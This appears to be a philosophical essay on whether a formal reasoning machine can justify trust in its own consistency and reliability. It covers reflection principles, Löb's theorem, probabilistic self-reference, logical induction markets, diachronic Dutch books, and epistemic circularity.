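Neither Invariance nor Generalisation alone implies uniform reflection. Invariance holds even if a system's commitments are just the system itself, and for systems like PA, Generalisation alone adds nothing the system can't already prove. Together, the two principles imply uniform reflection but nothing stronger.

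Horsten objects that Łełyk and Nicolai don't make clear what justifies Generalisation. Generalisation is plausible for the original axioms of PA, because someone who accepts all the induction axioms accepts them for the same reason, their form. But she accepts the added sentences only because PA proves each of them, and this supports the general claim only if she already trusts PA's proofs. In effect, the two principles let her move from ∀x□φ(x) to ∀xφ(x), and Weaver's example showed that no consistent machine of M's strength can always do this. The derivation still shows that anyone who rejects uniform reflection has to reject one of the two principles.

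### From believable theorems to reflection

Cezary Cieśliński's route uses a new predicate, B, for "believable". A sentence is believable if there is a good reason to accept it. Horsten's book gives the current version of the theory, which adds these principles to PA:

- Every theorem of PA is believable.
- If φ → χ and φ are believable, so is χ.
- If M has proved φ, it may conclude that φ is believable.
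- If M has proved that "φ(x) is believable for every x" is itself believable, it may conclude that ∀xφ(x) is believable.

M can apply these principles to the same sentences, "if p codes a PA-proof of φ(n), then φ(n)". PA proves that all of them are theorems, so M can prove that they are all believable. The third principle implies that this claim is itself believable, and the fourth then implies that the general statement, uniform reflection for φ, is believable too. M can also prove that uniform reflection remains believable after any finite number of repetitions.

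So far M has proved only that reflection is believable. The theory contains no principle that what is believable is true, and it proves no arithmetic that PA doesn't. Cieśliński leaves the step from believable to believed to the reasoner, who may believe reflection as long as she has no good reason against it. This condition would protect M if it started from Solovay's system. M could then prove that every sentence is believable, just as Weaver's axioms would let it prove that every sentence is assertible. But the negation of every sentence would be believable too, so M would have a reason against each one.

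*Reflecting on believability* (2024) analyses the theory's strength and argues that the results favour it over its main competitors. The fourth principle serves much the same purpose as Generalisation, so someone who doubts one will probably doubt the other. But Cieśliński's theory separates what M can prove from what a reasoner must decide for herself.

### Belief without a justification

Horsten thinks that every deductive route from PA to reflection has the same problem. Reflection doesn't follow from PA, so the argument needs a further premise, which needs its own support. In *On Reflection* (2021), he looks for a route that isn't an argument for consistency. He starts from a 1998 remark by Tyler Burge, who considers our belief that arithmetic is consistent to be knowledge but says that "no proof of it adds significantly to the ground for our belief".

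Horsten imagines a mathematician who fully accepts PA, has good reasons for its axioms, and has never asked whether PA is consistent. She then reflects in three stages:

1. She notices that she would accept any induction axiom, whatever formula it contains, and that the same goes for the rules of logic. She concludes that she is disposed to believe whatever PA proves.
2. She asks what would happen if she derived a contradiction, and realises that she would have to give up her commitment to PA. She can now either hold PA more tentatively or come to believe that it is consistent.
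3. She codes proofs as numbers, as Gödel did, and so comes to believe the sentence ¬□(0=1).

The first and third stages use some extra induction, but not enough to prove that PA is consistent. The new belief comes from the second stage, where the reasoner gives no argument for it. Horsten says that it would be irrational for her to stay undecided while fully believing PA, because she would be giving every axiom credence 1 while treating it as possible that they don't all hold. He concludes that she is entitled to believe that PA is consistent, and that she can even know it. On Crispin Wright's account of entitlement, she would have a right to rely on PA's consistency but not to believe it.

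The entitlement depends on her reasons for the axioms. Horsten credits Cieśliński with the example of someone who believes whatever a guru teaches simply because she assumes he is holy. If she notices that she relies on him and comes to believe he is reliable, she isn't entitled to this belief. The reasoner also doesn't have to choose belief at the second stage. Horsten knows mathematicians who aren't confident that ZFC is consistent, and he thinks they can reasonably use it more tentatively, even if their work looks the same as before. He therefore rejects Feferman's "ought to accept" and says only that a reasoner "can rationally come to believe" in consistency.

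At the second stage, the reasoner learns that an inconsistency would ruin her project, but this doesn't make an inconsistency any less likely. Horsten's conclusion therefore depends on whether her right to rely on something becomes a right to believe it once she notices that she relies on it.

In his book, Horsten also asks whether the same process leads to local reflection. It does for a sentence that PA can refute by calculation, such as 7 × 8 = 54, because a proof of the sentence would contradict the refutation. For a sentence that PA can neither prove nor refute, the mathematician has to ask whether PA might prove it even though it is false. He thinks she can understand this question only if she has at least the beginnings of a concept of truth. Global reflection requires a full truth predicate. His route is therefore most secure for the firm's claims about stress, where consistency is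 enough, and less secure for its claims about swaying.

### Does M accept anything?

The thesis applies to M only if M accepts PA. For Horsten, accepting a theory means believing its axioms and using it as a guide to action, for example by building a bridge to a design that relies on its theorems. M only lists sentences, and the way it lists the axioms doesn't show that it believes them. The firm uses M's output to build bridges, so the firm, rather than M, seems to have the commitment.

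Horsten's question about contradictions makes the difference clearer. A mathematician who derived a contradiction from PA would stop relying on it, while M would list the contradiction and eventually every other sentence. Engineers could program M to shut down when it lists a contradiction. But then M might be like someone who uses PA until she finds a contradiction, without believing that PA is consistent. Horsten admits that this attitude is hard to tell apart from full acceptance, so we can't tell from M's behaviour whether it accepts PA.

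If M does accept PA, then on Feferman's version of the thesis it ought to accept more than it can. It ought to accept that PA is consistent, and so accept T₁. It then ought to accept that T₁ is consistent, and so on. As long as M is consistent and a program can list its conclusions, those conclusions will never include everything it ought to accept. Horsten makes a similar point about people. If justified belief in a system always brought justified belief in its consistency, our powers in arithmetic would exceed those of any machine. Lucas claimed that they do, but few philosophers find the arguments for this convincing.

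Being committed to a system's consistency is also not evidence that the system is consistent. Quine was as committed to the consistency of his 1940 system as anyone who accepts PA is to PA's, but it was inconsistent. The commitment shows only that relying fully on a system conflicts with leaving its consistency open, and a reasoner can resolve that conflict by trusting the system less.

Any evidence has to come from the reasons for accepting the axioms. Zicchetti (2023), in *Soundness arguments and transmission*, asks whether a reasoner can justify believing that a system is sound by arguing that its axioms are true and its rules preserve truth. The answer depends on a dispute that began with perception. Liberals say that if a wall looks red to you, you are justified in believing it is red unless you have a reason to distrust your eyes. Conservatives say you also need a prior justification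 for trusting your eyes. Zicchetti argues that the soundness argument can justify its conclusion if the liberals are right, but not if the conservatives are.

If the firm already builds on M's proofs without reservation, it cannot coherently reject a copy's verdicts for fear that PA is inconsistent. But if it is still deciding whether to rely on M, knowing that doing so would commit it to M's consistency gives it no reason to think the bridges are safe.

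## Can a machine bet on its own correctness?

M has listed the theorem that a design is safe, and someone offers it a bet on that theorem. M pays 90 to enter the bet, then receives 100 if the theorem is true and nothing otherwise. If M's credence in the theorem is c, it expects to receive 100c, so it should accept if c is above 0.9 and refuse if c is below.

A machine that gives its theorems credence 1 would stake everything it has to win a penny. A machine with credence 0.99 expects to gain 9 from the bet above, but it would refuse to stake 1,000 to win 1. If it stakes 90 to win 10 on each of a hundred theorems, it makes a profit as long as more than ninety of them are true. Betting therefore looks like a way for M to rely on its conclusions without asserting a self-correctness principle. Past successes might help M choose a credence, but first we need to know how much credence M can have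 in its own correctness without contradicting itself.

### Is 99% confidence allowed?

An agent that is sure of its own correctness ends up believing everything, so in *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* Paul Christiano asked whether an agent could instead be 99% sure. He began with an agent that believes it is perfectly calibrated, so its credence in "at time T I give A credence p, and A is true" is p times its credence in the first half alone.

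If p is 1, these two credences are equal, so M gives credence 0 to "I am certain of A, and A is false". M is therefore certain that "if I am certain of A, then A". This is line 8 of Löb's proof, with "I am certain of" in place of "I can prove". If certainty also satisfies the three provability conditions, and M has time to work through the proof's twelve lines before T, then M becomes certain of A, whatever A is, even 0=1.

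In Christiano's looser version, the factor p may be off by 0.01, so M no longer has to be certain of the conditional. The proof then fails at line 11, because C1 applies only to what M is certain of. Christiano thought M might avoid the difficulty by never giving anything credence 1.

But the looser condition is still too strict, for a reason unrelated to Löb's theorem. Suppose that M rounds its credences to whole percentages. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence L that is provably equivalent to "at time T, I give L less than 50%". If M gives L 30%, then L is true, so M's credence in "I will give L 30%, and L is true" equals its credence in "I will give L 30%". The looser condition allows the first credence to be at most 31% of the second, so both credences must be 0. If M gives L 70%, then L is false, so M's credence in "I will give L 70%, and L is true" is 0. The condition requires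 this credence to be at least 69% of M's credence in "I will give L 70%", which must therefore be 0 too. The same reasoning applies to every percentage from 0 to 100, so M would have to rule out all of them, although it knows that it will give L one of them.

It doesn't help M, then, to trust itself slightly less if it can still see exactly what its own credences are.

### Credences that M knows only approximately

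In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász instead gave M only inexact knowledge of its own credences, in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. Christiano had brought the idea to a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the four disproved one version after another until, a day after the workshop was due to end, they found one that seemed to work. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* presents the result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem, because a language that can't define its own truth can still contain a function for its own "subjective probability".

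Let P(φ) be M's actual credence in φ, and let cr(φ) be the expression for this credence in M's own language. M's credences are *coherent* if they come from a weighting of possible worlds, with P(φ) equal to the total weight of the worlds in which φ is true. Each world settles every sentence in M's language as true or false, consistently with M's axioms. A coherent M therefore gives every theorem credence 1 and every contradiction credence 0.

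We would like M to know its own credences. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* starts with the obvious requirement, for all fractions a and b:

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < cr(φ) < b) = 1

No coherent assignment of credences meets this requirement. Let G be a sentence provably equivalent to cr(G) < 1. If P(G) were below 1, the requirement would make M certain that cr(G) < 1, and so certain of G. P(G) must therefore be 1. But then M is certain of G, and so certain that cr(G) < 1. By the requirement, P(G) is below 1, which is a contradiction.

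Christiano and his co-authors kept only one direction:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < cr(φ) < b) = 1

These ranges are open intervals, which leave out their endpoints. If M's credence in φ is 0.8, M is certain that it lies between 0.79 and 0.81, between 0.7999 and 0.8001, and so on. But M doesn't have to be certain that it is exactly 0.8, because some worlds contain numbers beyond the ordinary ones, and in those worlds cr(φ) can differ from 0.8 by less than any ordinary fraction. M can be certain of G in the same way, by being certain that its credence in G falls short of 1 by less than any ordinary fraction.

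The liar sentence here is "M gives this sentence less than 30%". If M's credence in it were above 30%, M would be certain of that, and so certain that the sentence is false, which would make its credence 0. If its credence were below 30%, M would be certain that the sentence is true, which would make its credence 100%. Its credence must therefore be exactly 30%. M then gives a 30% probability to its credence being slightly below 30%, and 70% to its not being below. Christiano didn't think this loss of precision mattered much, since as a programmer he never relied on exact comparisons of decimal numbers.

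To prove that such credences exist, the paper uses a fixed-point theorem:

1. Consider the collection of all coherent assignments. Any mixture of two of them is also coherent, and the collection is compact, which roughly means that any endless sequence of assignments in it keeps returning close to some member.
2. For each assignment P, list all the true statements of the form a < P(φ) < b and translate them into M's language. Match P with every assignment that is certain of the whole list. There is always at least one, because we can take a world in which cr refers to P and be certain of everything true in that world.
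3. By a theorem of Shizuo Kakutani's, some P is matched with itself. This P is certain of the correct ranges for its own credences.

The proof gives no method for finding this P, and no program could compute it. P gives credence 1 to everything PA proves and 0 to everything PA refutes, so a program that approximated P could separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no program can do if PA is consistent.

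### What M still can't believe about its credences

The scheme describes M from outside. Suppose M's own language also has a sentence E meaning "my credences are coherent and satisfy the scheme". The 2013 paper showed that M can't be certain of E. A later result shows that if M's credences are coherent and satisfy the scheme, M can't give E any positive credence.

The proof uses a sentence H that is provably equivalent to cr(E → H) < 1. Suppose that P(E) is above 0.

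1. Assume that E is true and that cr(E → H) < 1. Since E is true, the scheme holds, and M is certain that cr(E → H) < 1. This is equivalent to H, so M is also certain of E → H. But then cr(E → H) is 1, which contradicts the assumption. So if E is true, cr(E → H) is 1 and H is false.
2. M can prove this too, so it gives credence 0 to "E and H". The sentence E → H is then false in exactly the worlds where E is true, which means that P(E → H) is 1 − P(E). This is below 1.
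3. By the scheme, M is certain that cr(E → H) < 1, and so it is certain of H. Its credence in "E and H" must then equal its credence in E, which is above 0. This contradicts step 2.

Christiano asked whether a machine could be 99% confident in itself. Here M can't even be 1% confident, although E means only that M's opinions about bridges are coherent and that M knows roughly what they are, not that they are correct. M can be certain of individual cases if we allow a small margin of error. But it can't believe the general statement, just as PA can prove that each finite part of itself is consistent but not that the whole is.

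An assignment can be certain of E if it itself violates the scheme. Suppose an assignment P satisfies the scheme, and a second reasoner is certain of everything that is true when cr refers to P. This reasoner is correctly certain that the credences called cr are coherent and satisfy the scheme, but those credences are P's rather than its own.

In *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, Schechter derives a contradiction from an even weaker requirement. It seems irrational to give any credence to "A is true, and the rational credence in A is 0". Let L be equivalent to "the rational credence in L is 0". Then "L is true, and the rational credence in L is 0" is equivalent to L, so the rational credence in L is 0. This proves L, since L is equivalent to that conclusion. But the rational credence in something we have proved isn't 0. The argument uses only a few simple facts about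 the logic of "and", so giving up the law of excluded middle doesn't avoid the contradiction.

One reply Schechter considers is that L has no rational credence. The 2013 assignment suggests another. It gives L credence 0 and satisfies the requirement, but M isn't certain that it does, so M can't use the requirement as a premise to prove L. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) points to a similar choice among theories of truth. Some drop the principle that whatever counts as true is so, and others drop the rule that whatever one has proved counts as true. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* proposes a theory that leaves quotation to a separate truth predicate and may establish only that the probability of a sentence lies somewhere between 0 and 1.

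### A market in theorems

To bet, M needs credences that a program can compute. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that sets prices for sentences of arithmetic every day. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 otherwise, so its price represents a credence. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover publishes its results. By day n, for example, it has published every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. The aim is to have sensible prices long before the proofs arrive.

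On this approach, prices are sensible if no efficient trader can exploit the market. A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy and sell at the current prices. It is efficient if the time it takes on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. We value its holdings in every world that the theorems published so far don't rule out. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible gains across these worlds are unlimited while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount.

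If the price of "1+1=2" stayed at 0.50 forever, a trader could buy one share a day and make 0.50 on each after the proof appeared. Traders can also profit from sentences that never get a proof. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ, and shares in φ cost 0.20 and shares in ψ cost 0.30. Ten shares of each cost 5 in total and are worth at least 10 in every remaining world.

The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficient trader exploits the market. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet it. The program gives each trader a budget, combines the traders into one, and searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ on day n. Such prices exist because traders' orders must vary continuously with price, without jumps. A trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must therefore do neither at some price in between.

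As a result, prices can become accurate before proofs are found. Suppose the firm has a quick method for producing a new design every day, and PA can prove each design safe, but the proofs get longer so fast that the theorem prover falls further behind. The price of "design n is safe" on day n still tends to 1. If it kept falling below 0.99, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof and collect the difference. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the rest.

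The prices are also calibrated in the long run, with some exceptions. Suppose the market keeps setting prices of about 0.8 for a sequence of sentences that PA can settle. If the proportion of them that PA proves approaches a limit, that limit is about 80%. But the proportion may not approach a limit. One sequence in the paper consists of blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on. All the sentences in a block have the same truth value, which depends on a digit of π that no efficient program can predict. A price of 0.5 is reasonable for each sentence, but after a block of a billion true ones, far more than half of the sentences so far are true, so the prices look badly calibrated.

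### The price of consistency

Let f be any function that a program can compute, however fast it grows. If PA is consistent, the price on day n of "no proof of 0=1 has f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to 1, because each of these sentences is a theorem and the result about designs applies to them. Similarly, if the bridge's stress never exceeds the limit but PA can't prove this, the price on day n of "the stress exceeds the limit within f(n) steps" tends to 0.

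Garrabrant and colleagues admit that this is less impressive than it sounds, because a machine could do as well by assuming that every system is consistent until it sees a contradiction. But that machine would trust inconsistent systems for a very long time. If an efficient program lists inconsistent systems, the market learns to distrust each of them in time, even if their shortest contradictions are extremely long.

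If PA is sound, the price of "PA is consistent", without any bound on the length of proofs, instead approaches a number strictly between 0 and 1. If the price fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share when it dropped below 1/2, another below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. The trader would spend less than 1 in total, but its possible gains would have no limit, because PA never rules out worlds in which PA is consistent. If the price rose towards 1, a trader could profit in the same way by selling shares, because PA also never rules out worlds in which PA is inconsistent.

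If PA is consistent, the gap between this price and 1 reflects the weight that the market gives to worlds in which only a number larger than every ordinary number codes a proof of 0=1, not the risk that someone will find a contradiction. The two differ even more for Solovay's system, which is consistent but proves that it isn't. The price of its full consistency tends to 0, while the price of its having no contradiction within f(n) symbols tends to 1.

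All these results are about what happens in the limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. Changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether a market meets the criterion, so M could set absurd prices for the first million days and still satisfy every theorem above. The firm therefore can't use the theorems to judge whether today's price for today's bridge is any good.

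They also assume that the theorem prover is consistent. If it ever published a contradiction, no possible worlds would be left in which to value the traders' shares. No trader could then have unlimited possible gains, so every market would meet the criterion, however bad its prices. M's growing confidence in PA is therefore a reliable response to PA's consistency only if we assume that PA is consistent.

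### A bet that nobody can collect

Suppose M bets 90 to win 10 that PA is consistent. If PA is inconsistent, a program that checks all possible proofs will eventually find a proof of 0=1, and M will lose its 90. If PA is consistent, the search never ends, so the bookmaker never has to pay M.

Whether anyone can settle a bet on a sentence depends on the sentence's form. In the table, a bet counts as settled only when a calculation has decided it, because the parties may not trust M's proofs.

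| M bets that ... | Can M find out that it has lost? | Can M find out that it has won? |
|---|---|---|
| the stress stays below the limit for the first 10,000 steps | yes | yes |
| the stress stays below the limit at every step | yes | no |
| PA is consistent | yes | no |
| the swaying drops below the threshold at some step | no | yes |
| however long the bridge has been swaying, it will be still at some later step | no | no |

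This is a problem for reading credences as prices. If M cares only about how much money it will have on some future date, it should pay nothing for the bet on consistency, even if it is almost certain that PA is consistent. M's refusal to pay would then tell us nothing about its credence. (M might also take the bet because it has nothing to lose if PA is inconsistent, but that is a different reason and has little to do with how likely PA is to be consistent.)

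The parties could agree that the bookmaker pays when some system proves that PA is consistent. PA can't prove this if it is consistent, so they would need a stronger system. T₁ would settle the bet at once, because the consistency of PA is one of its axioms, but a bookmaker who doubts PA has no reason to accept a proof in T₁. If they accept proofs in M's own system, M can win bets on false sentences. A machine that used Solovay's system would win a bet on "PA is inconsistent", even though that sentence is false if PA is consistent.

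The logical induction market has the same weakness. It values shares by the worlds that remain possible instead of waiting for bets to be settled, so a trader who holds shares in "PA is consistent" may have only an unrealized profit. The theorem prover alone determines which worlds remain possible. The calibration result also compares prices with what PA proves, so if PA proved a false sentence about the swaying, a high price for that sentence would count as a success.

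M can still make smaller bets on itself. It can bet that nobody will find a contradiction in PA this year, collect its winnings in December and bet again. It can also bet on one bridge at a time, and the firm in effect places such a bet when it builds to M's design. Each of these bets has a result, but no finite series of wins settles the bet on consistency, which also covers every year and every proof still to come.

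### Trusting tomorrow's credences

M may also want to rely on what it will think later, for example when it puts off a decision until it has had more time to calculate. In "Belief and the Will" (1984), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that your credence in A now, given that your credence in A tomorrow will be r, should be r. It follows that your credence today should be the average of the credences you might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely you think each one is. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, give the example of someone who thinks her credence is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.2 later. Her credence now should be 0.4.

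Van Fraassen supported the principle with a *Dutch book argument*. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to the person accepting them but together lose her money whatever happens. Zollman and Dorst describe someone who has credence 0.5 in a coin landing heads. She knows that tomorrow she will be certain of heads if it lands heads, but will still have credence 0.5 in heads if it lands tails. Her expected credence tomorrow is therefore 0.75, which violates the principle. Today a bookmaker pays her 0.50 for a ticket on which she must pay 1 if the coin lands heads. If it does, she loses 0.50 overall. If it lands tails, the bookmaker sells her two tickets on heads tomorrow at 0.50 each. Both are worthless, so she again loses 0.50 overall.

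David Lewis had already used bets placed at different times to argue that people should update their credences by the standard rule for learning from evidence. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) notes that such arguments are especially controversial because they seem to prove too much. For example, Ulysses expects that when he hears the Sirens, he will be certain that he should steer towards them. Van Fraassen's principle implies that he should be certain of it now. Ulysses instead has his crew tie him to the mast, which seems right. A bookmaker who knew about the Sirens could make a sure profit from Ulysses's change of mind, but this only shows that his credences will go wrong later.

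Other counterexamples work the same way. In 1991 David Christensen imagined a drug that makes people confident that they can fly. Someone who has just taken it shouldn't be confident before it takes effect. William Talbott used forgetting as an example in the same year. You may be certain of what you had for dinner tonight and know that in a year you will only be able to guess, but this is no reason to be less certain now. Van Fraassen (1995) observed that most of the critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, and defended a more general principle without relying on Dutch books.

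Zollman and Dorst argue that the dispute depends partly on whether people know their own credences. Suppose that tomorrow the woman with the coin doesn't know that her credence in heads is 0.5. If she has to announce it as a price, she can infer from the announcement that the coin landed tails. She then either corrects her credence, which removes the violation, or ignores what she has learned and loses money. But if the bookmaker must fix all the bets in advance, without seeing how she responds, there is no Dutch book against her. She could also obey the principle by ignoring the evidence when the coin lands heads, but then she would know less and be no better off.

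Van Fraassen's principle fails for a machine M that reasons about arithmetic, even if nothing will impair M's judgment. Let A be a sentence equivalent to "tomorrow my credence in A will be below 0.5". If M's credence in A tomorrow is 0.3, then A is true. So M's credence in A today, given that it will be 0.3 tomorrow, should be 1, not 0.3 as the principle requires.

The market handles such sentences much as the 2013 assignment does. If a sentence is true exactly when its price on day n is below 0.8, that price tends to 0.8 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest imagining a friend with a precise brain scanner, who asks how likely it is that your credence in this very claim will be below 80% at ten o'clock tomorrow. Becoming more confident in the claim gives you a reason to be less confident, and vice versa. Your credence ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell which side of 80% the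 scanner will show.

Their *Self-Trust theorem* is a weaker relative of van Fraassen's principle. Roughly, M's price for φ today, conditional on its price for φ on some later day being above p, is at least p. If p is 0.99, this is close to what Christiano was looking for. M can give a sentence a low probability today and still give it at least 99% conditional on later giving it more than 99%. The theorem doesn't conflict with the impossibility result, because we prove it about M's prices from outside, for one sequence of sentences at a time, and M doesn't have to believe a general statement that its prices are trustworthy.

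The theorem holds only if the condition on M's later prices is blurred. The sentence A would refute a version with a sharp condition, because A is false if its later price is 0.5 or more, so today's price conditional on that should be 0, not 0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues replace the sharp condition "the later price is above p" with a weight that is 0 for later prices up to p, rises steadily to 1 between p and p + δ, and stays at 1 above that. If φ counts as 1 when true and 0 when false, the theorem states that today's expected value of φ times the weight is at least p times the expected weight, with an error that shrinks to 0 over time. When the later price of A is above 0.5, it exceeds 0.5 by so little that the weight is almost 0, so the cases where A is false barely affect the expected values.

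Van Fraassen's principle is a rule about what a rational person should believe, and its critics can reply that she sometimes has good reason to distrust her future self. The Self-Trust theorem, by contrast, follows from the fact that no efficient trader can exploit the market. Avoiding exploitation by efficient traders is also easier than meeting the standard behind ordinary Dutch book arguments, since anyone who misses a single mathematical truth can lose money to a bookmaker who knows it. Zollman and Dorst similarly argue that if we don't blame a person for failing to solve a very hard problem, we shouldn't test her against a bookmaker who can solve it.

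The Sirens would distort Ulysses's later judgment, but nothing similar distorts the market's later prices, which the same program calculates with more theorems and more time. In the theorem, "the price on day 1,000" means the number that this program would calculate for that day. If the firm's engineers know that a faulty chip will make M print 0.99 for every design tomorrow, the printout is not a price in this sense, and M should disregard it.

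## Can a good track record show a machine that it is reliable?

If M wins 92 of its first 100 bets on its own theorems, a credence of about 0.92 in the next theorem looks reasonable. People judge thermometers, doctors and weather forecasters this way. But this method requires someone to decide which of M's answers were right.

The firm can build the bridges and see whether they stand. This tests M's theorems together with the engineers' figures for the steel, so a collapse may be due to an error in those figures rather than in M's theorems. If a bridge stands for ten years, that checks only ten years of steps, while M's theorem was about every step. The firm could instead run the simulation for 10,000 steps and compare the stress with the limit. That tests M's mathematics alone, but only for claims that a calculation can settle, and the firm hardly needs M for those. For other claims, the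 easiest way for M to check whether a design is safe is to search its own list of theorems, which already contains the sentence "the design is safe".

### A gauge that marks its own readings

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel described this mistake in 2000, using an example retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*. Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge indicates, though she has never checked it. The gauge is reliable, but Titelbaum points out in *Tell Me You Love Me* that she has no justification for believing either that it is or that it isn't. One day she sees that the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. From these two beliefs, she infers that the gauge was right and makes a note of it. After a hundred days she has a hundred such notes, and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

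If the gauge had been right on only 60 of those days, Roxanne would still have scored it 100 out of 100, because on the other 40 days she would have believed its wrong reading and marked it as correct. A gauge stuck on "full" would get the same score. Since a perfect score is certain whether or not the gauge is reliable, it is no evidence of reliability. If Roxanne began with credence 0.5 that the gauge is right 99% of the time and 0.5 that it is right 60% of the time, she should end with the same credences.

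Now suppose she measures the fuel with a dipstick on ten days, and the gauge agrees each time. If errors on different days are independent, the probability of ten agreements is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, for the good gauge, and 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006, for the bad one. Her credence in the good gauge should rise from 0.5 to over 0.99, whereas even a hundred checks that the gauge could not fail would have left it at 0.5.

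M can rigorously build a record like Roxanne's, since for each theorem φ it can prove "φ is provable, and φ". A machine running on Solovay's system could do the same, and its record would show no errors even though it would include the entry "I have proved that PA is inconsistent, and PA is inconsistent". The record also leaves out the cases that matter. It can include only sentences M can prove, and by Löb's theorem these are the only sentences for which M can already prove □φ → φ.

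Vogel was arguing against reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne reads the dial reliably, the gauge is reliable, and so is induction. Reliabilism therefore implies that she comes to know that the gauge is reliable, which Vogel thought plainly wrong. In 2002 Stewart Cohen argued that the problem affects every theory on which a source can give you knowledge before you know that the source is reliable.

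If you must know that a source is reliable before you rely on it, knowledge of reliability is no longer too easy to get, but it seems to become impossible. To learn that a source is reliable, you need to know that some of its results are true. To know that, you have to rely on the same source or another one, whose reliability you also must know first. Ancient sceptics used this circle, the problem of the criterion, to argue that we should suspend judgment.

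### Alston's defence of circular arguments

Alston (1986) asks in *Epistemic Circularity* how we could show that sense perception is reliable. Suppose you believe that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. I can check by looking, but then I rely on perception too. I could set up a camera, but someone has to look at the photographs. Now suppose we check a large sample of perceptual beliefs, find that 97% are true, and infer that perception is reliable. This argument is *epistemically circular*, because we have to rely on perception to accept its premises. It isn't circular in the ordinary sense, because the conclusion isn't one of the premises.

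Alston argues that, on the liberal view of perception, the inference can still justify its conclusion, because you can be justified in believing each premise without already being justified in believing that perception is reliable.

He objects that the conservative view leads to a regress. If looks need support from a justified belief that they are reliable, then looks and that belief together should need support from a further belief, and so on. Something has to be enough by itself at some point, and he asks why looks alone shouldn't be.

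The circle does limit what the argument can do. The argument can't persuade anyone who really distrusts perception, because that person won't accept the premises. The circle also rules out what Alston calls full reflective justification, in which you show that you are justified in every premise you use, including those you use to show this. If you try this, you soon have to use the claim that perception is reliable as a premise. Alston concludes that no belief can be justified in this way, though many beliefs are justified.

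In a 1993 book he was less satisfied with the result. He observed that if crystal-ball gazing is reliable, its track record can show that it is, just as with other sources. He called this offering "a stone instead of bread", because we ask whether a source is reliable in order to tell trustworthy sources from the rest, and the result doesn't help us do that.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this puzzling after his earlier defence, and suggests that he meant two kinds of showing. A circular argument may justify a person's belief and still fail to convince an audience that doubts the source. The firm is such an audience. It has to choose between machines, and a machine on Solovay's system would produce a record as good as M's. Even if Alston is right that M's record could justify M in believing itself reliable, the firm can't use that record to choose.

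### When is a circle harmful?

Michael Bergmann argued in 2004 that some epistemic circles are malignant and others benign. According to the encyclopedia, he held that the difference depends on whether you already have doubts. If you believe that your colour vision is unreliable, or have considered the question and suspended judgment, you lose your justification for beliefs based on it. You can't regain that justification with an argument that uses those beliefs as premises. Without such a doubt, the circle may be benign. The firm has asked whether M is reliable and has not yet answered, so for the firm the circle is malignant.

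Roxanne's case is a problem for this account because nobody doubts the gauge. She has never learned whether it is reliable, and it still seems that she can't find out by her method. *What's the matter with epistemic circularity?* (2014) argues, with qualifications, that using a questionable source to assess itself is not especially illegitimate. If so, Roxanne's mistake comes earlier, when she trusts an unchecked gauge to tell her how full the tank is.

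It may matter more whether the record could have turned out badly. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* calls it foolish to test a crystal ball with itself, and dogmatic to think a witness reliable only because he says so. But it argues that a critical listener can use a rich body of testimony to judge the witness who gave it. A plausible reason is that someone who describes an evening in great detail has many chances to contradict himself. Alvin Goldman made a similar point about vision in 1999. Random errors in our vision would give us masses of inconsistent beliefs, and we would notice. However, systematic errors might be consistent with each other.

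Errors are easier to detect when sources are partly independent. Suppose Roxanne's car has a second fuel gauge with its own float, and each dial has eight marks. If one gauge pointed to a mark at random, the chance of the two agreeing ten days in a row would be about one in a billion. Ten agreements therefore rule out random error almost completely. But if the factory painted both dials one mark too high, the gauges would agree every day and always be wrong.

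A second program, written by other engineers, could check M's proofs in the same way. Agreement between two sources is evidence only against errors that they wouldn't share. The second program would probably catch a bug in M's code, but it wouldn't catch a false axiom that both programs use unless one of them derived a contradiction from it, and in Solovay's system no contradiction ever appears.

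### Certain of being calibrated

Weather forecasters have an independent check, because the next day shows whether they were right. A forecaster who gives a probability of rain every day could look back over her record to see whether she is calibrated. But Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved in 1982 that if she is coherent, she is certain in advance that she will be. ("Bayesian" here means someone whose credences obey the laws of probability and who changes them only by the standard rule for learning from evidence.) The theorem makes three assumptions:

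- She calculates all her forecasts from a single probability distribution, which she fixes at the start.
- She forecasts one day at a time, and takes into account everything she has learned so far, including how her earlier forecasts turned out.
- Whoever tests her chooses the test days without using the outcomes of those days. The test might cover every day on which she gives rain about 80%.

If the test covers infinitely many days, she gives probability 1 to the claim that the gap between her average forecast and the proportion of rainy days shrinks to zero. This is because if she thought it would rain on only 70% of the days to which she gives 80%, she would give those days 70% instead. So she believes that her errors are as unpredictable as the results of fair bets and will average out.

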